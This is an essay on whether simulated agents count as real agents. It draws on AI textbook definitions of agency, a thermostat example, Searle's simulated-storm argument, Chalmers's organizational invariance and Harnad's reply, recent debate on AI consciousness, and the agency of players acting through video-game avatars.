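# Are simulated agents real agents? Being inside a simulation and being affected by one

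## What an agent is, and what it means to simulate one

A simulated agent is a decision-making program that runs with a simulated body in a simulated environment. Economists build artificial markets out of such agents, game studios populate virtual cities with them, and engineers use them to test a robot's control software before anyone builds the robot. Both the people who work with simulated agents and the philosophers who write about them disagree among themselves over whether these programs are agents in the full sense or only representations of agents.

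A program controls a trader in a simulated stock market. At some step it compares the going price with a limit, finds the price high enough, and sells a hundred of the trader's shares. One number in the computer's memory falls by a hundred and another rises. No money moves, and nobody outside the computer ever owned the shares. Yet the trader would have kept them if the price had been too low, so it seems to have made a choice. The field's ordinary use of the word "agent" doesn't settle whether it did. In *Between the motion and the act*, von Csefalvay (2025), a modeller of epidemics, observes that AI researchers use the word for software that acts in the world, for instance by trading real shares, while modellers use it for entities that exist only inside a simulation. Von Csefalvay suspects that the two lie on one spectrum, but the essay mostly proposes a way to connect the two kinds of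 software and leaves open what a simulated sale amounts to.

### Two definitions of an agent

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors. Effectors can be hands, motors or, for software, strings of bits. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include even a clock, as a degenerate agent that moves its hands without perceiving anything. In a later edition of the chapter, they add the pocket calculator, which one could describe as choosing to display "4" after someone keys in 2 + 2, but they concede that this description would hardly help anyone understand calculators. Russell and Norvig treat the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", and on that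 view the question about a simulated trader is whether it is useful to describe it as an agent.

Franklin and Graesser (1996) point out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that a definition this wide makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, taking input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting. Under their own, narrower definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts so as to affect what it will sense in the future.

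The last condition excludes a payroll program, because its output does not normally affect what it senses later. The program reads hours and rates of pay and produces payslips, and the next month's hours come from new timesheets. It also fails the requirement of acting over time, since it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again. The boundary is not sharp, since wages paid in May have some bearing on the hours people work in June, and Franklin and Graesser expected their definition to fail in borderline cases. It is still useful for classifying programs. A spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, while one that corrects text as a person types might well be. A thermostat qualifies because the heat it switches on changes the temperature it reads next.

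Franklin and Graesser also hold that "systems are agents or not with respect to some environment", so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a room without light. They count the creatures of artificial-life programs, which "live" on a screen or in a computer's memory, as agents, but give no argument for doing so. By contrast, a 1991 definition by Brustoloni, which they quote, requires purposeful action "in the real world" and so excludes all software. Either wording would settle whether the simulated trader is an agent without any examination of the trader itself.

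An agent, in the sense needed here, is a system that senses its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals, so that its acts affect what it senses later. This last condition comes from the stricter definition. The goals can be modest and can come from somebody else. Poole and Mackworth say that a thermostat has built-in preferences, such as keeping a room pleasant, although it arguably does not know that it has them (*Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, 2023). They treat regarding something as having goals at all as a modelling assumption, which may suit one application and not another.

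### Environment, controller and simulation

An agent's environment is whatever lies outside the agent, supplies its inputs and changes in response to its outputs. It need not be physical. Russell and Norvig argue that the distinction between "real" and "artificial" environments is not what matters, in reply to an expected objection that keyboard input and characters on a screen are not a real environment. For example, a program that flies a flight simulator for a 747 has a harder environment than a robot that inspects parts on a physical conveyor belt, with fixed lighting and two possible actions. However, they were concerned with how difficult an agent is to design, which does not settle whether the program in the simulator is really flying.

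Inside the agent, Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents and Environments*, separate a body from a controller. The body's sensors convert stimuli into percepts, which are the inputs the controller receives. The controller sends back commands, and the body's actuators convert these into actions. At each time t the controller has a percept p(t) and a memory s(t), and two functions describe everything it does:

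s(t+1) = remember(s(t), p(t))

c(t) = command(s(t), p(t))

The first function updates the memory and the second produces the command c(t). Neither function takes the percept's origin as an argument, so a difference in the environment that doesn't affect the percepts doesn't affect the commands either.

Poole and Mackworth's running example is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. It orders 48 rolls if fewer than 60 are in stock and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. If not, it orders 12 when fewer than 12 are in stock and none otherwise. Suppose the average is $2.40, today's price is $2.10 and 50 rolls are left. The price is below the $2.16 threshold, so the program issues a command to buy 48. The purchase may not go through as commanded, because the shop may have run out or the price may change before the order arrives. In *agentBuying.py*, the version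 they wrote as teaching code, there is no shop, and the prices come from a typed-in list that begins 234, 234, 234, 234, 255.

In the narrow sense set out in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a computer simulation is a program that explores the behaviour of a mathematical model step by step, calculating each state of the system from the previous one. The philosopher Paul Humphreys also required that the model represent its target correctly, which oddly implies that an inaccurate simulation is not a simulation. His requirement also excludes simulations of invented worlds, which have no original to represent, whereas an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry expressly allows the system to be imaginary. A simulation, then, is a running computer process whose states stand for the states of some other system, real or invented. The environment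 it computes is a simulated world, and the world that contains the computer is the outside world.

A simulation differs from other computational environments in that its data stand for something else. *A Trading Agent*, by Poole and Mackworth, describes software that bids on a user's behalf on an auction site until it reaches the user's price limit. Like the paper buyer, this program encounters only data. But the auction site's records are the bids themselves, not representations of bids made elsewhere, and the user has to pay.

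Social scientists also call a simulation "agent-based" when each individual in it follows its own local rules. The best known is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which individuals from two groups occupy the squares of a chessboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even a mild preference for neighbours from the same group can turn a mixed board into a fully segregated one. The earlier version of the encyclopedia entry describes the model's agents as individuals who are happy or unhappy where they live, while the revised version describes them as squares of two colours, coded with preferences. Both descriptions fit the same model, so we cannot conclude that a simulation contains agents just because it is called "agent-based".

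### Embedded agents, simulated agents and models

A controller can run in more than one setting. In *Embedded and Simulated Agents*, a section of the first edition of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth distinguish three arrangements:

- An embedded agent runs in the real world, where its sensing and its actions take place.
- A simulated agent runs with a simulated body and environment: another program accepts its commands and returns suitable percepts.
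- An agent system model consists of models of the controller, the body and the environment, from which one can work out how the agent would behave.

An agent has to be embedded to do its job. Simulation lets engineers debug a controller when the body is expensive or the environment dangerous, and test combinations of conditions that would be hard to arrange. With a model, they can prove in advance that, for example, a robot will never get stuck in a maze. They don't have to run anything to do this, and the model need not contain the controller's actual code. In a simulated agent, the controller does run, and it may be the same program that will later drive the machine.

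"Embedded" has a second meaning in the theory of agents. Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Embedded Agents*, contrast Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to improve. Emmy is smaller than that environment, is made of the same stuff, and has no well-defined input and output channels. Their "embedded" means "contained in the world one reasons about", which is independent of Poole and Mackworth's distinction. For example, a program whose code was stored in the memory of a simulated world, where other programs could overwrite it, would be embedded in Demski and Garrabrant's sense and simulated in Poole and Mackworth's. Poole and Mackworth's sense is the one needed to compare real with simulated surroundings. Where an agent embedded in Demski and Garrabrant's sense ends and its environment begins is a separate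 dispute, which is sharpest for patterns in cellular automata.

### One thermostat, two rooms

Suppose a thermostat program takes a reading once a minute. If the reading is below 20 degrees it sends the command "on"; otherwise it sends "off".

In the first case, the program is connected to a real room. A sensor on the wall converts the air temperature into the number 19.6. The program compares 19.6 with 20 and sends "on". A relay closes, and a two-kilowatt heater releases 120,000 joules of heat over the next minute. The air warms, and the sensor sends the program a higher number.

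We can connect the same program to a simulated room, which can be a single line of arithmetic that adds 0.3 to the temperature if the last command was "on" and subtracts 0.2 if it was "off". Five minutes of the simulation go as follows.

| Minute | Reading | Below 20? | Command | Change before the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | yes | on | +0.3 |
| 1 | 19.9 | yes | on | +0.3 |
| 2 | 20.2 | no | off | −0.2 |
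| 3 | 20.0 | no | off | −0.2 |
| 4 | 19.8 | yes | on | +0.3 |

If the real room warmed and cooled at these rates, the first four columns would describe both runs. In each run, the program uses the same instructions to read a number, compare it with 20 and switch its output. The processor really compares 19.6 with 20 even when the room is simulated. The runs differ in where the program's input comes from and where its output goes. In the real room these are a sensor and a relay, and in the simulation they are two stored numbers.

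But in the simulated run no heater releases 120,000 joules, and raising the number from 19.6 to 19.9 warms nobody, much as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. The computer gives off a little heat, but about the same amount whether the number rises or falls.

The two rooms can also differ in what happens next. Someone may open a window in the real room at minute 3 and bring the reading down to 18.9. That can happen in the simulated room only if the programmer has written windows into it. The program would output "on" at 18.9 in either room, which is why Russell and Norvig expect an agent that works in a simulator to work in a real environment with the same kinds of percepts and actions. Poole and Mackworth caution that how much a simulation reveals depends on how well its model captures the environment.

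A simulated room's temperature is stored in the same computer as the thermostat program, so a careless programmer could easily let the program look up facts about the room that no sensor has delivered. Russell and Norvig warn that programmers must resist this temptation "at all costs", because an agent has to build its picture of the environment from percepts alone. A real thermostat's casing and wiring limit what reaches its program, but in a simulation the programmer has to maintain that limit.

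We can analyze an agent system model of the same thermostat by hand, without running it. In this room, any temperature below 20 rises by 0.3, to less than 20.3, and any temperature of 20 or more falls by 0.2, to no less than 19.8. This proves that once the temperature is between 19.8 and 20.3, it stays there.

Some systems are part physical and part simulated. *Validation of HVAC Hardware-In-the-Loop Simulation* (Ramaraj and Sparn) describes a laboratory system at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory that connects a physical thermostat and physical heating and cooling equipment to a simulated house. The equipment really heats and cools, but the house exists only as a calculation, so calling the whole system "real" or "simulated" would hide which parts are physical.

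Three questions therefore need separate answers in each case. The first is whether the system is an agent. The answer doesn't depend on the system's practical effects, since the payroll program pays real wages and still fails Franklin and Graesser's definition. The second is whether its environment is made of physical things like air and brick, records that people treat as binding, or numbers that stand for something else. The third is what passes between the simulation and the outside world, in either direction. This could be heat, money, information, or a controller that someone copies out of the simulation and installs in a machine.

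## A simulated storm and who gets wet in it

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that since nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to drench anyone, nobody should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He repeated the argument in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, in a review of *The Mind's I*, an anthology edited by the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The same reasoning seems to count against treating simulated agents as real agents. If a simulated storm isn't a storm, then perhaps a simulated trader isn't a trader and doesn't make real choices.

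### Searle's argument

Searle argued against a view he called "strong AI", which holds that having a mind is nothing more than running the right program. Any computer, whatever it was made of, would then have a mind if it ran that program. He used the example of thirst because physiologists know something about how it arises. The kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the production of angiotensin. Angiotensin enters the hypothalamus and triggers neurons there, and their firing is a large part of what causes thirst.

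A computer can simulate every stage of this process, just as it can simulate a five-alarm fire, an internal combustion engine or lactation. But the simulated fire doesn't burn down a neighbourhood, the engine doesn't power a car, and the lactation doesn't produce milk. Searle saw no reason to treat thirst differently, so if the program ended by printing "Boy, am I thirsty!", that would be no evidence that the machine wanted a drink. He then imagined the same program running on millions of old beer cans, rigged to levers and powered by windmills, with cans banging together in place of neurons firing. At the end, a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. Strong AI implies that this contraption must be thirsty, which Searle thought absurd.

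Taken alone, the storm comparison is an argument from analogy. It adds mental states to a list of things that a simulation does not produce. Searle includes them because he holds that mental phenomena are as much a part of biology as digestion or the secretion of bile. Readers who believe that thinking is more like arithmetic than digestion will not accept this.

For those readers Searle had a separate argument, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for matching Chinese symbols, and his written answers pass for a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. This argument doesn't depend on the comparison with simulated weather. In his review, Searle also allowed that a machine with a different chemistry might think, provided it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's.

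### The view from inside the storm

Hofstadter (1981) had answered the storm comparison a year before that review appeared, in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue between three students. Sandy, who studies philosophy, mentions that Dennett once made a sceptical point about simulated hurricanes. Chris, who studies physics, takes up the point, saying that when a computer simulates a hurricane, no 200-mile-an-hour winds tear its memory to bits and no rain floods the machine room.

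Sandy replies that a detailed enough program could include simulated people on the ground, and for them the hurricane would be genuine, "complete with drenching and devastation". Chris has assumed that every observer is equally well placed to judge what is going on. To see the storm, an observer outside the simulation needs what Sandy calls "computational glasses", meaning a way to decode the computer's memory. The broken links and radically altered variables found there are the flood and the devastation.

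The other two students, Chris and Pat, disagree. Chris objects that by this standard anything could count as a hurricane, as long as its effects looked like devastation through the right glasses. Pat, a biologist, points out that a radio operator decoding Morse code has a person at the other end, but there is no storm behind the computer's patterns. Sandy eventually admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, but partly retracts this for a simulation that includes every atom.

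Sandy's answer combines a claim about causes with a claim about experience. To illustrate the causal claim, suppose a simulated house loses its roof whenever the stored wind speed exceeds 60 metres per second. The wind reaches 65, and the program changes the roof's entry from "intact" to "gone". If the wind had reached only 55, the entry would not have changed. The simulated storm therefore affects the things simulated with it, whether or not anybody feels anything.

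The claim that the simulated people feel the rain assumes that a simulated person can feel something, which Searle denied. Someone who sides with Searle will say that the residents acquire an entry reading "wet" but have no sensation. So Hofstadter's answer does not refute Searle. It does undermine one piece of his evidence, the dry machine room, because the room would be just as dry if the simulated residents really were cold and miserable.

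Agency depends more on cause and effect than on experience. In a simulated storm, a program can move a simulated person indoors when the rainfall figure rises. This changes whether the rain falls on that person, and it doesn't require anyone to feel the rain.

### Chalmers's test

Rather than argue over storms and thirst one at a time, the philosopher David Chalmers looked for a general rule about what a simulation reproduces. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he had written in 1993, begins with the question of when a physical system runs a computation at all. His answer is that the causal structure of the system has to mirror the formal structure of the computation. In the simplest case, the computation has internal states S, inputs I and outputs O, with a rule for every combination of state and input:

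(S, I) → (S′, O′)

A physical system implements this computation if we can map its physical states, inputs and outputs onto the formal ones so that the rules hold as causal laws. Whenever the system is in a state that maps to S and receives an input that maps to I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O′. This must hold for every rule, including rules that aren't triggered on a particular day.

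The thermostat program described earlier shows why the unused rules matter. Over five minutes it sent the commands on, on, off, off, on. A recording of those commands would match the program's output for those five minutes. But the recording would have sent "on" at minute 1 even if someone had heated the room to 25 degrees, so it does not implement the program. Chalmers uses the requirement that the unused rules also hold to argue against Searle's suggestion that, under some interpretation, the wall of his room is running a word processor. The requirement also clarifies the phrase "only a picture of an agent". A film of a man running from a storm is only a picture of an agent because it would show him running the same way whatever the storm did.

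A single label for the state of a whole system is too coarse for something like a brain, so Chalmers describes the state as a list of elements, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system. A list of 1,000 elements with ten possible values each has 10^1000 possible states. An implementation has to make the right transition from every one of them, which hardly any physical system could do by accident.

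He then defines the causal topology of a system as the pattern of interaction among its parts, leaving aside what the parts are made of and how the connections work. A property is an organizational invariant if the system keeps it through every change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, swapping a neuron for a chip that responds identically, and replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

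Most properties fail this test. If we bring an airplane to the ground and keep its causal topology intact, it is no longer flying. If we gradually replace the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, it eventually stops breaking down food and extracting energy. Being a tube of toothpaste also fails, since we can replace the toothpaste with peanut butter without changing the pattern.

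Chalmers holds that mental properties pass, but he needs different arguments for different kinds. What he calls psychological properties, such as learning and belief, are properties that we characterize by their causal role. If believing something consists in being in a state that interacts with other states in a certain way, then any system with the same pattern of interactions has the belief. (He makes an exception for properties such as knowledge, which depend partly on the environment.)

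How an experience feels is harder, because feeling does not seem to be a matter of causal role. Here Chalmers argues by reducing the opposite view to absurdity:

1. Suppose that the feel of an experience depends on the material. Then a brain and a silicon system with the same causal topology could have different experiences.
2. Turn the brain into the silicon system by replacing its neurons a few at a time. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in less than a tenth of their parts and yet have different experiences, for example of red and of blue.
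3. Install the silicon version of the differing circuit next to the neural one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch changes the experience from red to blue and back.
4. The causal topology stays the same throughout, so the person notices nothing and behaves as before, however often someone flips the switch.

Chalmers finds it incredible that experience could dance about like this unnoticed, and concludes that experience is an organizational invariant too.

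Chalmers therefore holds that a simulation with the same causal topology as its target replicates the target's organizational invariants and only simulates its other properties. Being a hurricane is not an organizational invariant, because wind and air are essential to the notion of a hurricane. This is why he thinks we can learn nothing about minds from the simulated storm.

The rule applies only where the simulation shares the causal topology, and many simulations don't. An evacuation model might represent a thousand people fleeing a storm as a single density flowing through the streets. It could predict the traffic well, but it has no separate part for each person, so nothing in it corresponds to one person's choice of road. Matching behaviour is not enough either. Chalmers mentions that a giant lookup table could produce the right behaviour without any mentality, so he rests his case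 on internal organization rather than on the Turing test.

### Harnad's furnace

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks people exempt minds from this rule without good reason. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), he accepts that a computer model can explain how almost any causal system works, but denies that a running model of a mind is a mind. A simulated furnace cannot heat a real house, only a simulated one. Nothing moves in a simulated solar system. The equation x² + y² = r² captures the structure of a circle exactly but isn't round. Harnad allows that artificial things can be real instances. A synthetic heart is a real heart because it pumps blood, which a computational heart can't do however faithfully it mirrors the organ's causal structure.

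In all these cases anyone can see what is missing. Cognition is different because only the one who has it can observe it, and Harnad believes people can imagine a simulation having it only because it is invisible to everyone else. Feeling might be a dynamical property like heat, which depends on a physical process and not just on the pattern the process follows. It wouldn't have to depend on neurons.

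If so, the switch in Chalmers's thought experiment could turn a person's feeling off and on again without anyone else detecting it. The person could do nothing to reveal the change, because Chalmers stipulates that inputs and outputs stay the same. According to Harnad, the argument's premise already contains its conclusion.

Harnad's objection seems right as a criticism of a supposed proof. Chalmers relies on our finding it incredible that a person's experience could change vividly without changing anything they think or say, and someone who is willing to believe that this could happen can reject his conclusion. But Harnad shows only that feeling could be like heat, and offers no evidence that it is. We can check a furnace for heat with a thermometer, but there is no agreed instrument for detecting feeling.

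Harnad also argues that sensing and moving are no more computational than flying is. A robot that could do everything a person can do would need sensors and moving parts, and no algorithm could replace them. He doubts that we could even divide a brain into a computing core and a set of sensory and motor attachments, because he thinks most of what a brain does is itself sensorimotor. Poole and Mackworth's distinction between an agent's controller and its body assumes such a division. The division is obvious in a thermostat, since we can unplug its program. Harnad treats whether it exists in animals as an empirical question.

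### What the test implies for agency

Chalmers and Harnad were both writing about minds. Agency, in the modest sense defined earlier, combines several properties, and whether a simulated version is real depends on the property.

A system can select an action in response to input whatever it is made of. A thermostat program built from transistors, water valves or Searle's beer cans would still select between "on" and "off", as long as its inputs caused those outputs in the same pattern.

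In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett pointed out that a program with the right connections to an oil refinery "really does control the refinery" rather than simulating control of it. He also reported that Searle had agreed, in conversation, that a silicon chip or a sufficiently fast machine made of beer cans could duplicate the brain's abilities of this kind, which Dennett called control powers. Searle did not withdraw that agreement in his published reply. He answered that a robot run by beer cans could behave exactly like a human being and have no mental states, just as steam and electric locomotives can pull the same train at the same speed on different principles.

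Dennett's example, however, depends on the program's connection to a real refinery. If an engineer connects the program to a simulated refinery instead, it no longer controls any oil. But it still selects a valve setting based on a pressure reading, and would have selected another setting if the reading had been different.

The thermostat program selects "on" or "off" in a thin sense, which requires only that one reading cause "on" and another cause "off". Searle's remark that a pocket calculator has no idea that "3" means 3 suggests a possible objection. The number 19.6 means nothing to the program, so perhaps we merely read the selection into it. This is a good reason not to say that the program judges the room to be cold, but the readings have their different effects however anyone interprets them.

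A simulated agent cannot move a real kilogram, for the same reason that it cannot fly. Lifting a kilogram by one metre takes about 9.8 joules. A program that changes a stored height from 0 to 1 delivers none of that energy to any object, and the computer would use no more energy if the stored mass were a thousand kilograms. Similarly, the simulated trader in an isolated machine cannot deliver shares to a buyer outside it.

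Whether the simulated thermostat senses its environment depends on what sensing means. It does not absorb light or respond to warm air, so it does not sense in that physical way, as Harnad says. It does enter a state that depends on the state of its environment, because the stored temperature of the simulated room determines what the thermostat program reads. It also meets Franklin and Graesser's condition that an agent's acts affect its later input, since that condition requires only a causal loop, whatever the loop runs through.

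The disputed component is the pursuit of a goal. A thermostat pursues a goal in the sense that its outputs bring the temperature back towards 20 degrees after a disturbance. This kind of pursuit is only a pattern of interaction, so it passes the test. Wanting a warm room is different. If wanting, like belief, is defined by its causal role, Chalmers's argument extends to it, and a simulation with the right organization would have real wants. Searle includes wanting to go to the bathroom among the mental states that he says running a program cannot produce. The test does not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether wanting is an organizational invariant.

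A simulated agent can therefore meet the modest definition of an agent without doing physical work outside the computer or wanting anything in Searle's sense. The storm comparison is a good argument against the claim that a simulated heater heats anything, but it gives us no reason to deny that the program switching the heater on and off makes a selection.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers and scientists still use the simulated storm, now mostly to argue about whether AI systems could be conscious. In April 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended the view that only living things are conscious in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth distinguishes simulating a mechanism, which means running an abstract computational version of it, from implementing the mechanism itself, and asks whether either would realize a further property such as consciousness.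 Nothing gets wet inside a weather-forecasting computer, because a rainstorm is partly defined by water and wind. A simulation of something is guaranteed to be the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation is clearly sufficient for a process that is itself a computation, but whether it is sufficient for consciousness is the point in dispute.

In this form the comparison is a caution against a hasty inference and proves nothing about machines. Seth's case against conscious computers rests on biology. For example, the neurotransmitter nitric oxide diffuses freely across cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places. Some neurons apparently fire in part to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If what a brain does depends on its material in this way, nobody could carry out the gradual replacement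 that Chalmers imagines. In *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, an earlier response to Seth, David Reichert suggests that the exact processes may matter less than this implies, since a machine might never see as he does and still have its own kind of visual experience.

In a footnote, Seth rejects Hofstadter's answer because it presupposes that computation is sufficient for experience. This is a correct criticism of the claim that simulated people would feel wet. It doesn't affect the causal claim, since the simulated roof comes off whether or not computation is sufficient for experience.

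Most replies to Seth address his claims about biology rather than the storm. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to base it on predictive processing, the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. A blog review, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, quotes a similar objection from Matthias Michel, who notes that sponges, bacteria and yeast also regulate themselves in the way Seth connects with consciousness.

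The same review defends Chalmers's switch. Seth had pointed out that people can fail to notice a change in their experience, as experiments on change blindness have found. The reviewer answers that people in those experiments typically aren't paying attention to what changes, while the person in Chalmers's story is attending to the colour as it changes. Seth had also cited the philosopher Ned Block's charge that the replacement argument assumes its own conclusion, but according to the review, Block has since changed his mind.

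*Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI consciousness* (Reichert, June 2026) is the most direct treatment of the storm. Reichert accepts the comparison as a reminder that simulations do not inherit every property of what they simulate, which is how he reads Seth. He criticizes people who treat it as a refutation, and he finds two arguments in what they say. One is that a simulation of consciousness is not consciousness. If "simulation" means a fake, this is true by definition, but it does not answer someone who claims that the computer is really conscious. The other is that a simulation of a brain is not a brain and therefore is not conscious. This assumes that consciousness depends on something the brain has and the simulation lacks, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Reichert adds that it would be just as wrong to assume the opposite.

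Reichert illustrates the alternative with an example from his colleague Shamil Chandaria. A computer simulation of a pocket calculator's hardware contains no plastic or wires, but one can do the same sums on it. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* makes the same point with a simulated Atari console, on which people can play the original games. The storm and the calculator suggest opposite conclusions, so we need to know which of them a given property resembles. Selecting an action resembles the calculation, because it consists in producing the right output for each input. Whether consciousness does too is still unsettled, and Reichert takes no side.

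Reichert also observes that whether one system simulates another depends partly on interpretation. A weight on a spring and a swinging pendulum approximately obey the same equation, so a computer that solves the equation is no more a simulation of one than of the other. The label "simulation of a trader" likewise depends on how people choose to read a program's numbers. Someone could read the same program as a thermostat that switches off above a certain temperature. Under either reading, the program compares a number with a limit, and its output depends on the result.

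Seth is more willing to accept that a simulation could be intelligent than that it could be conscious. Because intelligence is broadly a matter of doing things, he allows that a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as the real thing, and he grants that computers do play a version of chess. But when discussing consciousness, he says that living systems have "skin in the game" because they constantly have to maintain themselves to go on existing. If we required the same of goals, the program that moves a simulated person out of the storm would not have a goal of its own, because it keeps running whether or not the person reaches shelter. Simulated organisms might be an exception, if simulated life can count as life.

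## A player's avatar and a fully simulated person

In a video game, a player outside the computer makes the choices and a simulated body carries them out. A fully simulated person, if anyone managed to build one, would have a simulated brain as well. People might say the player, the character and the simulated person are all "in" a simulation, although each has a different relation to it. A game can also cost someone money even if they are not in it in any sense.

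### Biosims and pure sims

In an excerpt from his book *Reality+* (2022) in the magazine *Nautilus*, Chalmers defines being in a simulation as interacting with it: people are in a simulation if their sensory inputs come from it and their motor outputs affect it. At the start of the film *The Matrix*, the hero Neo's biological body and brain lie in a pod in the outside world. His brain is therefore physically outside the simulation, but everything he sees comes from the simulation and everything he tries to do happens there. Once he takes the red pill, his senses respond to the outside world and he is no longer in the simulation.

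Chalmers calls Neo, in *The Matrix*, a biosim, a biological being outside the simulation and connected to it. A pure sim is a simulated being whose brain is also part of the simulation, like most of the people in Daniel Galouye's 1964 novel *Simulacron-3*. A mixed simulation contains both, as when Neo meets Agent Smith, a pure sim. Chalmers also counts Guy, in the 2021 film *Free Guy*, as a pure sim, since he is a non-player character who exists only as part of a video game. Guy's partner, Molotov Girl, is the character of a woman with an ordinary life outside the game, and Chalmers counts her as a biosim.

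An ordinary player is only partly a biosim, because someone at a desk still feels the chair and hears the doorbell. Even a good headset supplies mainly sights and sounds. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) mentions that a hot shower and a skateboard crash would be hard to simulate for a biosim. In *Simulation Scenarios*, a later reply to Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith (2024) explains that the jolts and scrapes of a crash act on sensors all over the body, so we can infer little about simulating them from progress in simulating vision.

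### Four relations to a simulation

Chalmers's definition mentions only inputs and outputs. To compare players with simulated characters, we need to distinguish four relations that something can have to a simulation:

- The simulation computes it, meaning that the program works out its states from one step to the next.
- It receives input from the simulation.
- It sends output to the simulation.
- It depends on the simulation for its existence, so that it would cease to exist if the simulation ended for good.

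Each relation can occur without some of the others. A spectator at a video-game tournament receives input from the game but sends none. A weather station can feed live wind speeds into a flight simulator without receiving anything from it. A company that sells only clothes for avatars might fail if the virtual world where it trades closed, even though no program computes the company.

Suppose a man bets £50 on a tournament he doesn't watch. His team loses, a friend phones with the result, and he pays. If a few numbers in the game had been different, he would have kept his money, so the simulation has affected him. Chalmers, in *Finding meaning in the virtual world*, counts making a difference as one sense of being real, and says money lost trading Bitcoin is a real loss. The man's £50 is a real loss too. But he is not in the game, because it supplies none of his perceptions and doesn't respond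 to his choices.

| | Does the simulation compute it? | Does it receive input from the simulation? | Does it send output to the simulation? | Does it depend on the simulation for existence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | No | Yes, through a screen or headset | Yes, through keys or gestures | No |
| Avatar | Yes | Its stored state changes, but it has no controller to receive percepts | Yes, but only as the player commands | Yes |
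| Pure sim | Yes, including its brain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-player character | Yes, including its controller | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bystander who loses a bet | No | No, only news of the result | No | No |

The pure sim and the non-player character have the same answers in every column, so if a simulated person is more of an agent than a shopkeeper in a fantasy game, the reason must lie in how their controllers work, not in how they relate to the simulation. The player and the pure sim are made of different things, but both are in a loop where their actions change what they sense later, while the bystander has no such loop with the game.

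The program that computes a pure sim's brain needs a computer, but it could outlast the simulated world it started in. An engineer could save the program, shut down the simulated city around the sim, and connect the program to another simulated body or to a robot. An avatar copied in the same way would have nothing to control it, because its player is outside the simulation.

### What a player does through an avatar

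In the virtual world Second Life, people talk, trade and even marry through avatars. The philosopher J. David Velleman noticed that they describe their avatars' acts as their own. A user might report "I went up to the professor after class" after sitting alone at a computer, and a quadriplegic user might say "I ran all the way." Velleman concludes that the user "literally performs fictional actions". He agrees that nobody literally ran, because there were no legs to run with, but he denies that the user's agency is also make-believe. The more obvious interpretation is that such remarks are entirely make-believe, like a child calling a doll her baby.

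His argument begins with the differences between a virtual world and a children's game. Children playing pirates can turn their ship into a spaceship by saying it is one, but a Second Life user who wants a pirate ship has to get an avatar to build or buy it. If one child pretends to stab another, there is no fact about whether the wound is fatal until the children agree on it, and a video replay wouldn't help them. A virtual world, by contrast, contains facts that its users don't yet know and can discover only by sending an avatar to look.

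Because the world resists them in this way, users bring their own attitudes to it. A user who sends an avatar into an unexplored region is curious about what is there and does not have to imagine a curious character, whereas a child can invent a pirate's greed without wanting any treasure.

Velleman then argues that what users intend changes with practice. Beginners think about which keys to press, much as someone learning to type thinks about each finger. A practised typist simply decides to type "run". In tennis, a player who tries to make the racket hit the ball will probably miss, and does better to treat the racket as an extension of the arm. Similarly, experienced users stop intending to operate the avatar and instead intend to walk across the room. Their own beliefs and desires produce these intentions, which directly control the avatar. Velleman thinks this relation makes people the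 agents of their own bodily movements, so he concludes that it also makes users the agents of what their avatars do.

D'Cruz objects that virtual worlds resist us less than the real one does. Second Life has no ingrown hairs or "green card hassles", and its inhabitants are freer to choose their problems, so crediting them with real agency "seems somewhat unearned". This is a fair point about the stakes in Second Life, but it doesn't seem to count against agency, since a chess player also chooses the problem on the board and still makes real moves. Velleman himself sets a more serious limit. He is describing committed users who keep a single avatar for a long time, so his argument from skill would not cover someone who tries a game for ten minutes and watches the keyboard throughout.

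On the rival view, virtual acts don't exist at all. The philosophers Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman apply Kendall Walton's theory that a fiction is anything that serves as a prop for imagining. In *Emotion and Ethics in Virtual Reality*, Alex Fisher explains that, on their view, the data in the computer and the images in the headset are real, but they only prompt us to imagine people, places and events. Fisher defends this view against the charge that it trivializes what people do to one another in virtual worlds. Victims of sexual assault in virtual reality have described lasting distress. According to Fisher, the wrongs are real acts, such as pressing buttons or speaking into a microphone, that inflict a horrible experience on another person. Those acts can also be real bullying or extortion.

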